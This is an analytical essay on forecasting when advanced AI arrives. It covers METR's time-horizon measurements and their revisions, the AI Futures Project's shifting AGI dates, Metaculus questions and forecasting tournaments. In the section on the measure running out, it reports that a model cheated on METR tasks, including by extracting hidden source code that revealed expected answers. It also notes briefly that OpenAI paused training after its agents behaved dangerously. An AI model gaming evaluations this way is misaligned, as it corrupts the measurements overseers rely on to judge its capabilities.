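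Some evidence of acceleration comes from a different measure. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR investigated Anthropic's internal research in autumn 2026 and found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). That result covers one company's models on its own version of a capability index. It also dates the change to late 2025, so it doesn't explain a faster trend from 2024.

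### The March 2026 correction

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep curves, a common precaution against overfitting. The penalty made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve crosses the 50% line at a longer task, so the penalty inflated recent 50% horizons. Removing it lowered them by up to 20%.

METR then tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. In one test, it edited the results for Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made the model's record strictly better, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Opus 4.6 had failed a few very easy tasks, and the curve could fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which pushed the 50% point out to longer tasks. Removing the failures allowed a steeper curve, with its 50% point at a shorter task length.

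Excluding the publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from five machine-learning research tasks, which Anthropic said it had not trained on. METR also found that its researchers' estimates of how long a task takes are typically within a factor of four of the true time. The tasks with the longest estimates therefore probably take less time than estimated, since overestimation is likely to have pushed them to the top of the range. Roughly adjusting for this and excluding the public tasks lowers the estimate for Opus 4.6 to 5 hours 20 minutes.

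The adjusted horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes is less than half the published 12 hours. The difference is 1.2 doublings, so the adjustment delays the forecast date for any later threshold by only three to eight months, depending on the doubling time. Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, argued in a METR (2026) note on the measure's limitations that the slope of the long-run trend matters more than any one model's horizon.

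### From a trend to a date

Extending the trend takes a starting value, a doubling time and a required horizon:

time to wait = doubling time × log₂(required horizon / current horizon).

A work-year of 2,000 hours is 125 times as long as 16 hours, so the time horizon has to double about seven times to reach it. That takes 1.7 years at 89 days per doubling, 2.3 years at four months and 3.7 years at 196 days. The table uses the start of April 2026 as its starting date and also includes results for a work-month, for ten work-years and for an 80% success rate, where the starting horizon is 3 hours 6 minutes.

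| Required horizon | 89 days | 4 months | 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours), 50% success | January 2027 | May 2027 | January 2028 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours), 50% success | December 2027 | July 2028 | December 2029 |
| Ten work-years (20,000 hours), 50% success | October 2028 | September 2029 | October 2031 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours), 80% success | July 2028 | May 2029 | April 2031 |

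For a horizon of one work-year at 50% success, the choice of doubling time moves the date by two years. Requiring 80% success instead adds 7 to 15 months, and requiring a horizon ten times longer adds 10 to 21 months. The doubling time therefore matters most to someone who knows the required horizon to within a factor of about ten, which few people do. The dates for a work-month and for ten work-years are 1.7 to 3.7 years apart, and METR's data don't show which of these horizons would correspond to AGI or to a large economic effect.

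For models since 2023, METR's 95% interval for the doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which puts the work-year date between April 2028 and April 2029. Changing the starting year produces a range of dates twice as wide, so a forecaster who relied only on METR's stated error for one doubling time would be overconfident.

All these dates assume a constant doubling time. METR found that this assumption fitted its data up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a hyperbolic curve, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. But Kwa accepts that growth should eventually become faster than exponential if AGI would have no upper limit on its horizon. In the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, which uses these data, changing only the strength of that effect can move one date from 2028 to 2050.

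The original paper used the long-run trend to forecast a one-month horizon in 2030, and Kwa still thought in January 2026 that the forecast had held up well. Extending the same slope from Mythos Preview puts the one-month horizon earlier, in January 2028, because recent models are already well above the old trend line.

### Clean tasks and real work

One group of objections is that METR's time horizons overstate what AI systems can do. METR's contractors see the code for the first time, so they need longer than an employee who knows it. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers and thinks its task times are probably longer than an expert would need. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the sample of people is small and biased, and that the tasks are unrealistic. Almost all are self-contained, with no colleagues to coordinate with and few penalties for mistakes. METR has also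 found that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it.

The usual reply is that a constant error changes the trend's level but not its slope. If METR's hours are five times too high, the work-year date moves 7 to 15 months later. Kwa argues that even errors that grow with task length would have little effect on the doubling time, because the tasks span a factor of about 10,000. But METR had human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and Kwa passes on a colleague's warning that, with so few of the longest tasks timed, a systematic error there could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

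The same reply applies to other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the measurements to areas such as self-driving and using a computer through its screen, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizon lengths. Horizons for mathematics were close to those for software, while those for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter. If horizons double every four months, one that is 100 times shorter takes 2.2 years to grow to the length of the longer one today.

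This reasoning fails if the gap is widening. It might be, because developers can train models extensively on any task that a program can score, and METR's suite consists of such tasks. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real research work at OpenAI and Google is already falling further behind the trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the company's agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

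Fitting METR's curve to those four percentages, with each group placed at the geometric middle of its range, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's recent trend, but from a far lower level. If that pace continued, the 50% horizon would reach a work-year in late 2030. In the same fit, the 80% horizon barely grows, from 13 to 16 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extensions of METR's trend predict. The fit uses only two success rates per date, and the 80% values are well outside the range of tasks that OpenAI reported. Still, the figures make it hard to treat the difference between tests and real work as a fixed delay at every success rate.

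In its November update, METR included some tasks that depend on judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar for anyone who needs reliable work. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% horizons have, but it can't check this at 99%. Kwa estimates that checking would require about 300 varied, almost error-free tasks of each length. Taken literally, the fitted curve for Mythos Preview gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, but the data can't support an estimate that far up the curve.

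Even a correct horizon does not translate directly into economic impact. Kwa says that doubling the horizon does not double the share of work that AI can take over. An AI system that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. Most months-long jobs also involve other people, unlike METR's tasks. He therefore thinks there is no right answer to whether an AI system with a three-year horizon could replace an employee on a three-year project or would need regular feedback from a manager.

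### When the yardstick runs out

To locate the point where a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. According to The Decoder, only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours. As models began to solve the hardest tasks, the top of the interval moved further above the estimate, from 2.3 times the estimate for Opus 4.5 to 5.5 times for Opus 4.6. When METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker in May 2026, it warned that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks.

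The estimate for the next model depended heavily on how cheating was scored. In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's standard practice is to count cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Leaving out the cheating attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

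If the time horizon doubles every four months, starting from 270 hours instead of 11.3 brings forward the date it reaches a work-year by a year and a half. A forecast of the best model's horizon in mid-2026 could have been far too high or far too low, depending on a rule that few people would have thought to specify.

Marcus is less concerned, because the suite still has room to measure progress at 80% or 95% success. That would help with some comparisons, but METR derives its 80% horizon from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon. Better performance on very long tasks can lower the 80% figure by making the curve shallower.

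A longer suite restores the measurement but introduces a break in the series. This affects a forecast that Cotra, who now works at METR, published in January 2026. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recounts that her median for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought this much too conservative. Her forecast can't be scored on the old suite because her median was above its 16-hour limit. The work-week horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra on the new suite is close to her 80th percentile, which isn't very surprising for a single forecast.

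The same result is weak evidence about which trend to extend. Starting from 16 hours in April 2026, the three doubling times predict about 54, 39 and 28 hours by Astra's release in early September. A 40-hour work week is closest to the four-month trend's prediction, but METR's estimates have normally had errors of a factor of two in either direction, which would cover all three predictions.

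## The AI Futures Project and Metaculus: dates revised in public

The AI Futures Project, a small research organisation led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, for a long time based its forecasts mainly on METR's time horizons. It published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025 and has revised its dates several times since, usually giving reasons. Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. The forecasting platform Metaculus has kept two questions about AGI open since 2020, providing a second public record to compare with theirs.

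### The medians and the reasons for them

The AI Futures Project now uses "AGI" to mean *top-expert-dominating AI* (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project has listed both men's medians up to January 2026, and its later updates give the medians since then.

| Stated in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
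| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | before early 2029 | slightly earlier than in April |
| November 2026 | around the end of 2027 | around the end of 2027 |

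The last row is approximate because the November update gives only the range of its authors' estimates, which put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

The early entries don't all refer to the same threshold. Kokotajlo's 2030 date, from November 2020, was for a "point of no return", and his 2027 date, from November 2023, was for AI that could automate 99% of fully remote jobs. Some of the change in his dates may therefore come from the change in threshold.

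Lifland is unusually candid about his reasons. In July 2022 he moved his date ten years earlier because he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. He no longer remembers exactly why he moved it to 2038 and then to 2035, though he thinks it was partly from spending time around people with shorter timelines. Kokotajlo moved his date from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument Lifland and a colleague had developed. Their dates are therefore not independent, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between strangers would be.

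### What "2027" meant

The scenario's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing, Lifland said in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the scenario centred on 2027 because that was still his modal year and changing it would have been annoying. Other members had later medians, and co-author Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast outcome. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were somewhat later.

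The way the team wrote the scenario may also have made it fast. They wrote one period, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. If each step in a scenario takes its most likely length, the scenario leaves out the possible delays, which add up over several steps. Suppose a technology has to pass through four stages, each most likely to take three months but with a long right-hand tail (a gamma distribution with a shape of 2). A scenario that gives every stage its most likely length has the technology arriving in 12 months. But the most likely total is 21 months, the median is 23, and the chance of finishing within 12 months is only 5%.

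### The first model and titotal's criticism

The team published a model alongside the scenario to forecast when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, meaning an AI system that could do the work of an AI company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One version extended METR's trend in time horizons. In many of its simulated runs, the trend was *superexponential*, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before.

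In June 2025 a physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*. He objected that the superexponential curve had little justification, fitted METR's earlier data poorly and barely depended on the current state of AI. The current state matters little because the doubling times have a finite sum. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings take 5 / 0.1, or 50, months. The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 50 months, whatever its starting length.

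The table shows how long an AI system would take to reach a one-work-month horizon from three starting horizons. The first is close to the 80% horizon of the best models in early 2025, and the other two are a thousand and a million times shorter.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Constant five-month doublings | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 9.4 | 47 months | 31 months |
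| 0.9 seconds | 19.3 | 97 months | 43 months |
| 0.9 milliseconds | 29.3 | 147 months | 48 months |

Making the starting point a million times worse delays the date by more than eight years if doubling times are constant, but by only 16 months if they shrink. A forecaster who assumes shrinking doubling times can cite METR's measurements, but the date depends mostly on the assumed 10% reduction per doubling.

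The team corrected errors in the model, and in July 2025 Lifland moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033. He cited the corrections and "downlift", referring to a METR experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down.

Kokotajlo still defends the shape of the curve. He argues that if AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, its horizon must become infinite at some point. He illustrated this with a toy model, discussed in his comments on the AI Futures Project's blog. A person's performance on a task starts at h₀ and improves by h for each hour of work, while an AI system's starts at a higher level, a₀, but improves by only a. The person overtakes the system after (a₀ − h₀) / (h − a) hours. As a approaches h, that time grows without limit, even if a rises at a steady rate.

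A physicist in the same discussion replied that a superhuman coder doesn't need an infinite horizon. A programmer does perhaps ten years of actual programming in a career, so a system with a ten-year horizon would exceed any person. Kokotajlo accepted that an ordinary exponential with a lower required horizon was a reasonable alternative, and pointed out that the newer model could represent it. His argument supports some eventual acceleration, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or how strong it is, and the date depends on both.

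### The December 2025 model

The project replaced this model at the end of 2025. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reviews several forecasting methods, including extrapolating the revenue of AI companies. If revenue kept growing 4.1x a year from about $20 billion, it would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031, but the post notes that nobody knows what revenue corresponds to AGI. The new model estimates the effective compute needed for an *automated coder* (AC), then simulates how AI speeds up the research leading to it. A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a slightly lower threshold than the superhuman coder.

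The new model put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before then. New data contributed little to the change. Kokotajlo wrote that the model clashed with his intuitions and that he was mostly deferring to it.

Lifland adjusted the model's dates, moving the automated coder about a year and a half later and TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. He moved TED-AI earlier because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. His median for AGI hardly changed between November and January, since he had already seen the model's intermediate results.

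### How newspapers reported the change

The Guardian reported in January 2026 that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of the story, contrasts autonomous coding in 2027 with a new date in the early 2030s and gives 2034 for superintelligence, though it mentions that 2027 was only the team's "most likely" date. A reader of the project's blog interpreted the change as a four-year delay, from 2027 to 2031, and wrote that he trusted the forecasters somewhat less because of it.

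The medians had moved less. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. It then moved to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Lifland's coding median moved by roughly a year and a half, from 2030 for a superhuman coder to early 2032 for an automated coder. The delay would be somewhat longer if both forecasts used the same threshold.

The AI Futures Project identified several errors in the coverage. The Guardian and others had compared the old modal year with a date from the new model. That date came from one run with every input set to its median, so it was neither a mode nor a median, and it can differ substantially from the median of many runs. Several newspapers also presented the result as Kokotajlo's forecast, although it used Lifland's inputs, which the project's website displayed by default. The project admitted that it hadn't made its old medians or its new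 mode prominent, and it switched the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs. The year in the scenario's title also made the mistake easy to make.

### April 2026: data, measure and requirement

Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The time that had passed without an automated coder could only have pushed these dates later, so the other causes outweighed that effect.

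The largest listed cause was a faster current doubling time for METR's horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Part of the revision came from new models such as Claude Opus 4.6, which had continued the fast trend since 2024, and part came from METR changing its set of tasks, which made the same trend steeper. Without changing the definition of an automated coder, Kokotajlo also reduced the 80% horizon he thought one would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

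A constant-growth calculation roughly shows how much each change mattered. If the 80% horizon was one hour, reaching three work-years takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate. The faster doubling time cuts the wait by 19 months, and the lower requirement cuts it by another 6. Kokotajlo's median moved by only about 18 months because the doublings speed up anyway in the project's model.

That acceleration also makes the model less sensitive to the horizon requirement. Lifland thought an automated coder would need an 80% horizon of 125 years. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, he reported that replacing Kokotajlo's four-month doubling time with his own moved Kokotajlo's date from June to October 2028, and that then raising the requirement from 1 year to 125 moved it to December 2029. At a constant 4.5 months per doubling, the seven extra doublings would have added 31 months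 instead of 14. The new model therefore retains a milder form of the property that titotal criticised.

### August 2026: three methods that agreed

The August update, AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), changed the dates only slightly but added two other ways of estimating when an automated coder will arrive. One extends company revenue. The other, which the authors preferred, uses *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. It assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, so

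time to wait = doubling time × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (current uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20x. The table counts from August 2026 and changes one of these inputs at a time, using other values from the update.

| Inputs | Months to wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
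| Current uplift 4x, from a survey of Anthropic employees | 13 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift 1.04x, roughly his lower bound | 44 | spring 2030 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift 32x | 25 | September 2028 |

The required uplift matters little, which is an advantage over time horizons. The current uplift matters most, but the data on it are poor. Anthropic employees estimated their own uplift at 1.25x in one survey and 4x in another seven months later, but the first survey sampled heavy users of the company's coding tool. The authors also suspected that employees overestimate their uplift.

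All three methods gave similar dates, and Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because he had chosen the inputs without calculating the results first. But the same few people chose the inputs for every method, and some deferred to each other. The update acknowledges that they may have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views, and that Lifland had seen results from the simplified uplift model before setting his own inputs. Brendan Halstead, a third author, thought the model's probabilities were too confident. He reduced the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the chance of one by January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%.

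### Grading the scenario

The project also measures progress against *AI 2027*. It calculates how fast each quantity in the scenario has moved as a fraction of the predicted pace, then stretches the remaining dates accordingly. In early 2026 it estimated the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%, and in August it revised this to 70–90%. If the scenario's automated coder arrives at the start of 2027, 1.75 years after April 2025, then at 75% of the predicted pace it would take 1.75 / 0.75, or 2.3 years, and arrive in mid-2027.

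The 65% is an average of very different figures. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, pointed out that uplift had reached only 17% of its predicted level, while revenue had reached 80%. It argued that the average mostly reflected items less directly connected with real-world capability, such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if the whole scenario moved at the pace of revenue, but in mid-2035 if it moved at the pace of uplift. One of the forecasters replied that revenue had since exceeded the prediction.

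The measured pace also depends on the choice of average. In the first grading, averaging the 15 individual items gave a pace of 75%, and their median was 84%. Averaging within categories first gave 58% to 66%. The project preferred these lower figures because seven of the items concerned computing power, and it didn't want computing power to dominate.

In August the AI Futures Project dropped some items whose dates had passed. A commenter suggested also dropping public awareness of AI, the worst miss, because awareness does not affect the speed of progress. The argument is fair, but choosing items after seeing how they turned out makes the average less useful as a test. Part of the shortfall in the uplift figure came from correcting the baseline, because the team had lowered its estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting date.

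Some predictions were about events rather than quantities. The team judged its early-2026 chapter on the automation of coding very accurate, but the mid-2026 chapter, in which China's government consolidates the country's AI projects, appeared to be wrong. A forecaster can be right about the speed of AI progress and wrong about how governments respond to it.

### November 2026: one report moves everyone

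In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made their largest revision since the scenario. They now expected a *superhuman AI researcher* (SAR) in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. A company with a SAR would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029. Lifland moved further, since his April median for an automated coder, a lower threshold, had been mid-2030. In August he had written that 2030, his old date for a superhuman coder, looked more accurate than the old model's December 2028.

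The main cause was METR's report that Anthropic's models were now improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7x. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%. The December 2025 model had produced later dates largely because it assumed a smaller speed-up at this stage, an assumption that METR's estimate contradicts.

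The estimate is uncertain, though. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), the total speed-up ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on METR's assumptions about the difficulty of test questions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that METR's Ajeya Cotra called for much more and better concrete evidence.

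How far a forecaster should revise a forecast depends on how they weigh a surprising report against the model it contradicts. Suppose someone gives a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7x. A report that is five times as likely if the speed-up is that large as if it isn't raises the chance to only 17%. The report would have to be 24 times as likely to raise it to 50%. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model was probably wrong, and looked for the faulty assumption. That is reasonable when a model has existed for less than a year, but it means the earlier 4% did not include enough doubt about the model.

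They then ran several simple extrapolations, which gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They also kept only the runs of their model that matched a 1.7x speed-up in November, which gave a median of February 2027. Requiring the runs to also match a 1.2x speed-up in May made the date later. Several of these methods use figures from Anthropic, so an error in the company's data or in METR's reading of it would affect all of those methods.

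The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%. He thought many people were correcting an earlier failure to update. He points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5x speed-up six weeks before METR's report. If he is right, the size of the November revision reflects flaws in the August forecast as much as the new evidence.

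### Did they change their minds too much?

Kokotajlo's median went from 2027 in January 2025 to December 2030 a year later, then back to around the end of 2027. This reversal looks like overreaction. Augenblick and Rabin's test could check this, but it requires the probabilities he gave over time for arrival by one fixed date, not his medians.

The probability of AGI before 2028 can be traced approximately over time. Kokotajlo's January 2025 median of 2027 implies about 50%. The distribution he published in early 2026 implies between 10% and 27%, taken here as roughly 15%. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog cites 25% in April and 23% in August. The November range is 35% to 65%, with a midpoint of 50%.

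The squared changes are 0.1225, 0.01, 0.0004 and 0.0729, which add up to about 0.21. Using 35% or 65% for November gives a total of 0.15 or 0.31. His uncertainty, p(1 − p), started at 0.25 and is now between 0.23 and 0.25, so he moved a good deal without becoming much more certain. But a rational forecaster's total movement has to equal the fall in uncertainty only on average. For one who starts at 50%, the expected movement by the time the question is settled is 0.25, and even the highest of Kokotajlo's three totals is not far above that. The test therefore gives only weak evidence of excess movement, because it uses a few rough numbers from one forecaster.

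The August figures also show why medians are misleading here. Kokotajlo's median moved slightly earlier, while his chance of AGI before 2028 fell from 25% to 23%. That chance fell because four months had passed without AGI, leaving less time before 2028, even though he had become more optimistic about the following year.

Ryan Greenblatt published a revision that suits the test. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he raised his estimate of the chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. He said these guesses were unstable when he reflected on them. Any such instability moves the forecast without reducing uncertainty.

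Forecasters' moods changed together. Rob Wiblin, host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, described how OpenAI's first reasoning models convinced many people in early 2025 that transformative AI was close, and how opinion swung back in the second half of the year, to expecting it even later than before the models came out. In 2026 opinion swung toward earlier dates again, and by November *Mother Jones* quoted Kokotajlo as "scared, sad, and angry".

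The project attributed its 2025 swing mostly to correcting and rebuilding its models, and partly to disappointing evidence about how much AI helped programmers. It attributed the 2026 swing mostly to faster measured progress. Both are legitimate reasons to revise a forecast, but correcting a model gives little evidence of whether AI had slowed down.

### Metaculus's two questions

Metaculus combines the forecasts of many people, so one person's change of mind has little effect on its dates. Its easier question is when someone will announce the first "weakly general" AI. To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest, and score 90% on a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to. It must also match the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college admissions test, and learn to explore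 all the rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question, on the first "general" AI, requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test that has expert judges and includes images and sound. The system must also assemble a complicated model car, average 90% on a broad exam of academic subjects, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

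Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours reported that Metaculus's median forecast for general AI was about 50 years away in 2020 but had come down to 2031 by December 2024. In July 2026, Metaculus's list of questions showed October 2032. The median had moved more than a year later, about as much time as had passed, so the wait was still a little over six years, as with a constant hazard. Over the same period, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved nearly four years later and then about two years earlier.

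In 2020, Lifland forecast on Metaculus that weakly general AI would arrive in 2041. By 2023 the community's median was around 2026 or 2027, and in July 2026 it was August 2028. That is only a few months before the median Kokotajlo gave in August for TED-AI, which is a far more demanding threshold in most respects. Either Metaculus's forecasters expected much slower progress than he did, or they thought the test itself would take time.

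The second explanation is plausible, because the question requires one system to meet every condition and someone to verify it. The Loebner Prize has not run since 2019, and AI companies have little reason to train a flagship model on an old video game. A precise rule makes a forecast possible to score, but the date can then depend on a condition that nobody bothers to test. The published medians aren't enough to tell whether Metaculus users changed their minds too much, but the platform's records of the full distributions could be.

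### Forecasts with a condition attached

Until August 2026 the AI Futures Project hadn't settled whether its dates allowed for deliberate slowdowns. Its documents implied that they did, but some forecasters had assumed they didn't. In August the project decided to forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, and the November dates similarly assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. This decision may explain part of the change between earlier and later dates.

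Most planners want to know when a technology will arrive, but a conditional date is a forecast of when it will arrive if some condition holds. Suppose the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is 60% with no slowdown and 10% with one, and there is a 40% chance of a slowdown. The overall chance is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10%, or 40%. Someone who mistakes the 60% for the overall chance will overestimate how likely arrival is. The authors also argue for a pause, so they hope the condition of no slowdown will not hold.

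OpenAI paused some training of its latest models in August and September 2026 after its agents behaved dangerously. If a superhuman AI researcher has not arrived by the end of 2027, critics will call the forecast wrong and supporters will point to the pauses. Both could be sincere, because even a short pause breaks the project's August condition, while "substantial" in the November version has no agreed length. A rule written now could settle this, for example by extending the deadline by one month for every month in which all the leading companies stop training. A pause at one company would need different treatment, because its rivals could continue.

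Scoring only the cases in which nobody slows down introduces a subtler bias. Companies and governments are most likely to intervene when AI is advancing quickly and causing alarm, so slow progress would be overrepresented in the remaining cases. Conditional forecasts would then look too early even if they had been well calibrated for a world without pauses.

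## Forecasting tournaments: sceptics and worried experts put to the test

Kokotajlo and Lifland influence each other's dates, and Metaculus combines the forecasts of people who may never discuss them. Neither record shows what happens when people who disagree strongly have to argue with each other, or who turns out to be more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, has run several studies of both questions. The studies mostly concern the risk that AI destroys humanity. That risk depends partly on when powerful AI arrives, and the researchers asked about dates too.

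### The 2022 tournament

Between June and October 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which had 172 questions on threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were experts in a relevant field. The rest were *superforecasters*, people selected for their strong record in earlier forecasting tournaments.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate, so they gained by sharing useful facts and arguments.

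Even so, the groups barely changed each other's minds about AI. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Yet the two groups often agreed about what AI would be able to do in the next few years.

### The forecasts that have resolved

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how well each group did. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on four measures of AI progress.

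| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated how quickly AI would progress, the superforecasters by more. The superforecasters expected AI to win its first Olympiad gold medal in 2035, and the experts expected it in 2030. It happened in 2025, three years after they made their forecasts.

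On average (a geometric mean), the experts gave the four outcomes 2.8 times as much probability as the sceptics did, which makes their logarithmic score about one point better per question. If the outcomes were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by 65 to 1. But they are not independent, because all four reflect the same few years of improvement in language models. Someone who gave the experts' view a 30% chance beforehand should raise it to about 55% if the outcomes count as one typical result, and to more than 96% if they count as four independent results.

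Both groups were too optimistic about green technology, the experts more so. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecasts were $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but were more accurate only on AI. Their better AI forecasts could therefore come from general optimism about technology as well as knowledge of the subject.

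Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did much worse. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which favoured those rules. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, though the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

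### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

Some readers of the tournament's results doubted that the debate had been a fair test. Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments for AI risk before and couldn't absorb them while working on a dozen other questions. One participant reported that discussion declined as the tournament went on.

The institute therefore ran a smaller and more intensive study in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They used *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds.

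The researchers chose 11 sceptics who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the worried group, they recruited 11 AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom they expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended many of this second group.

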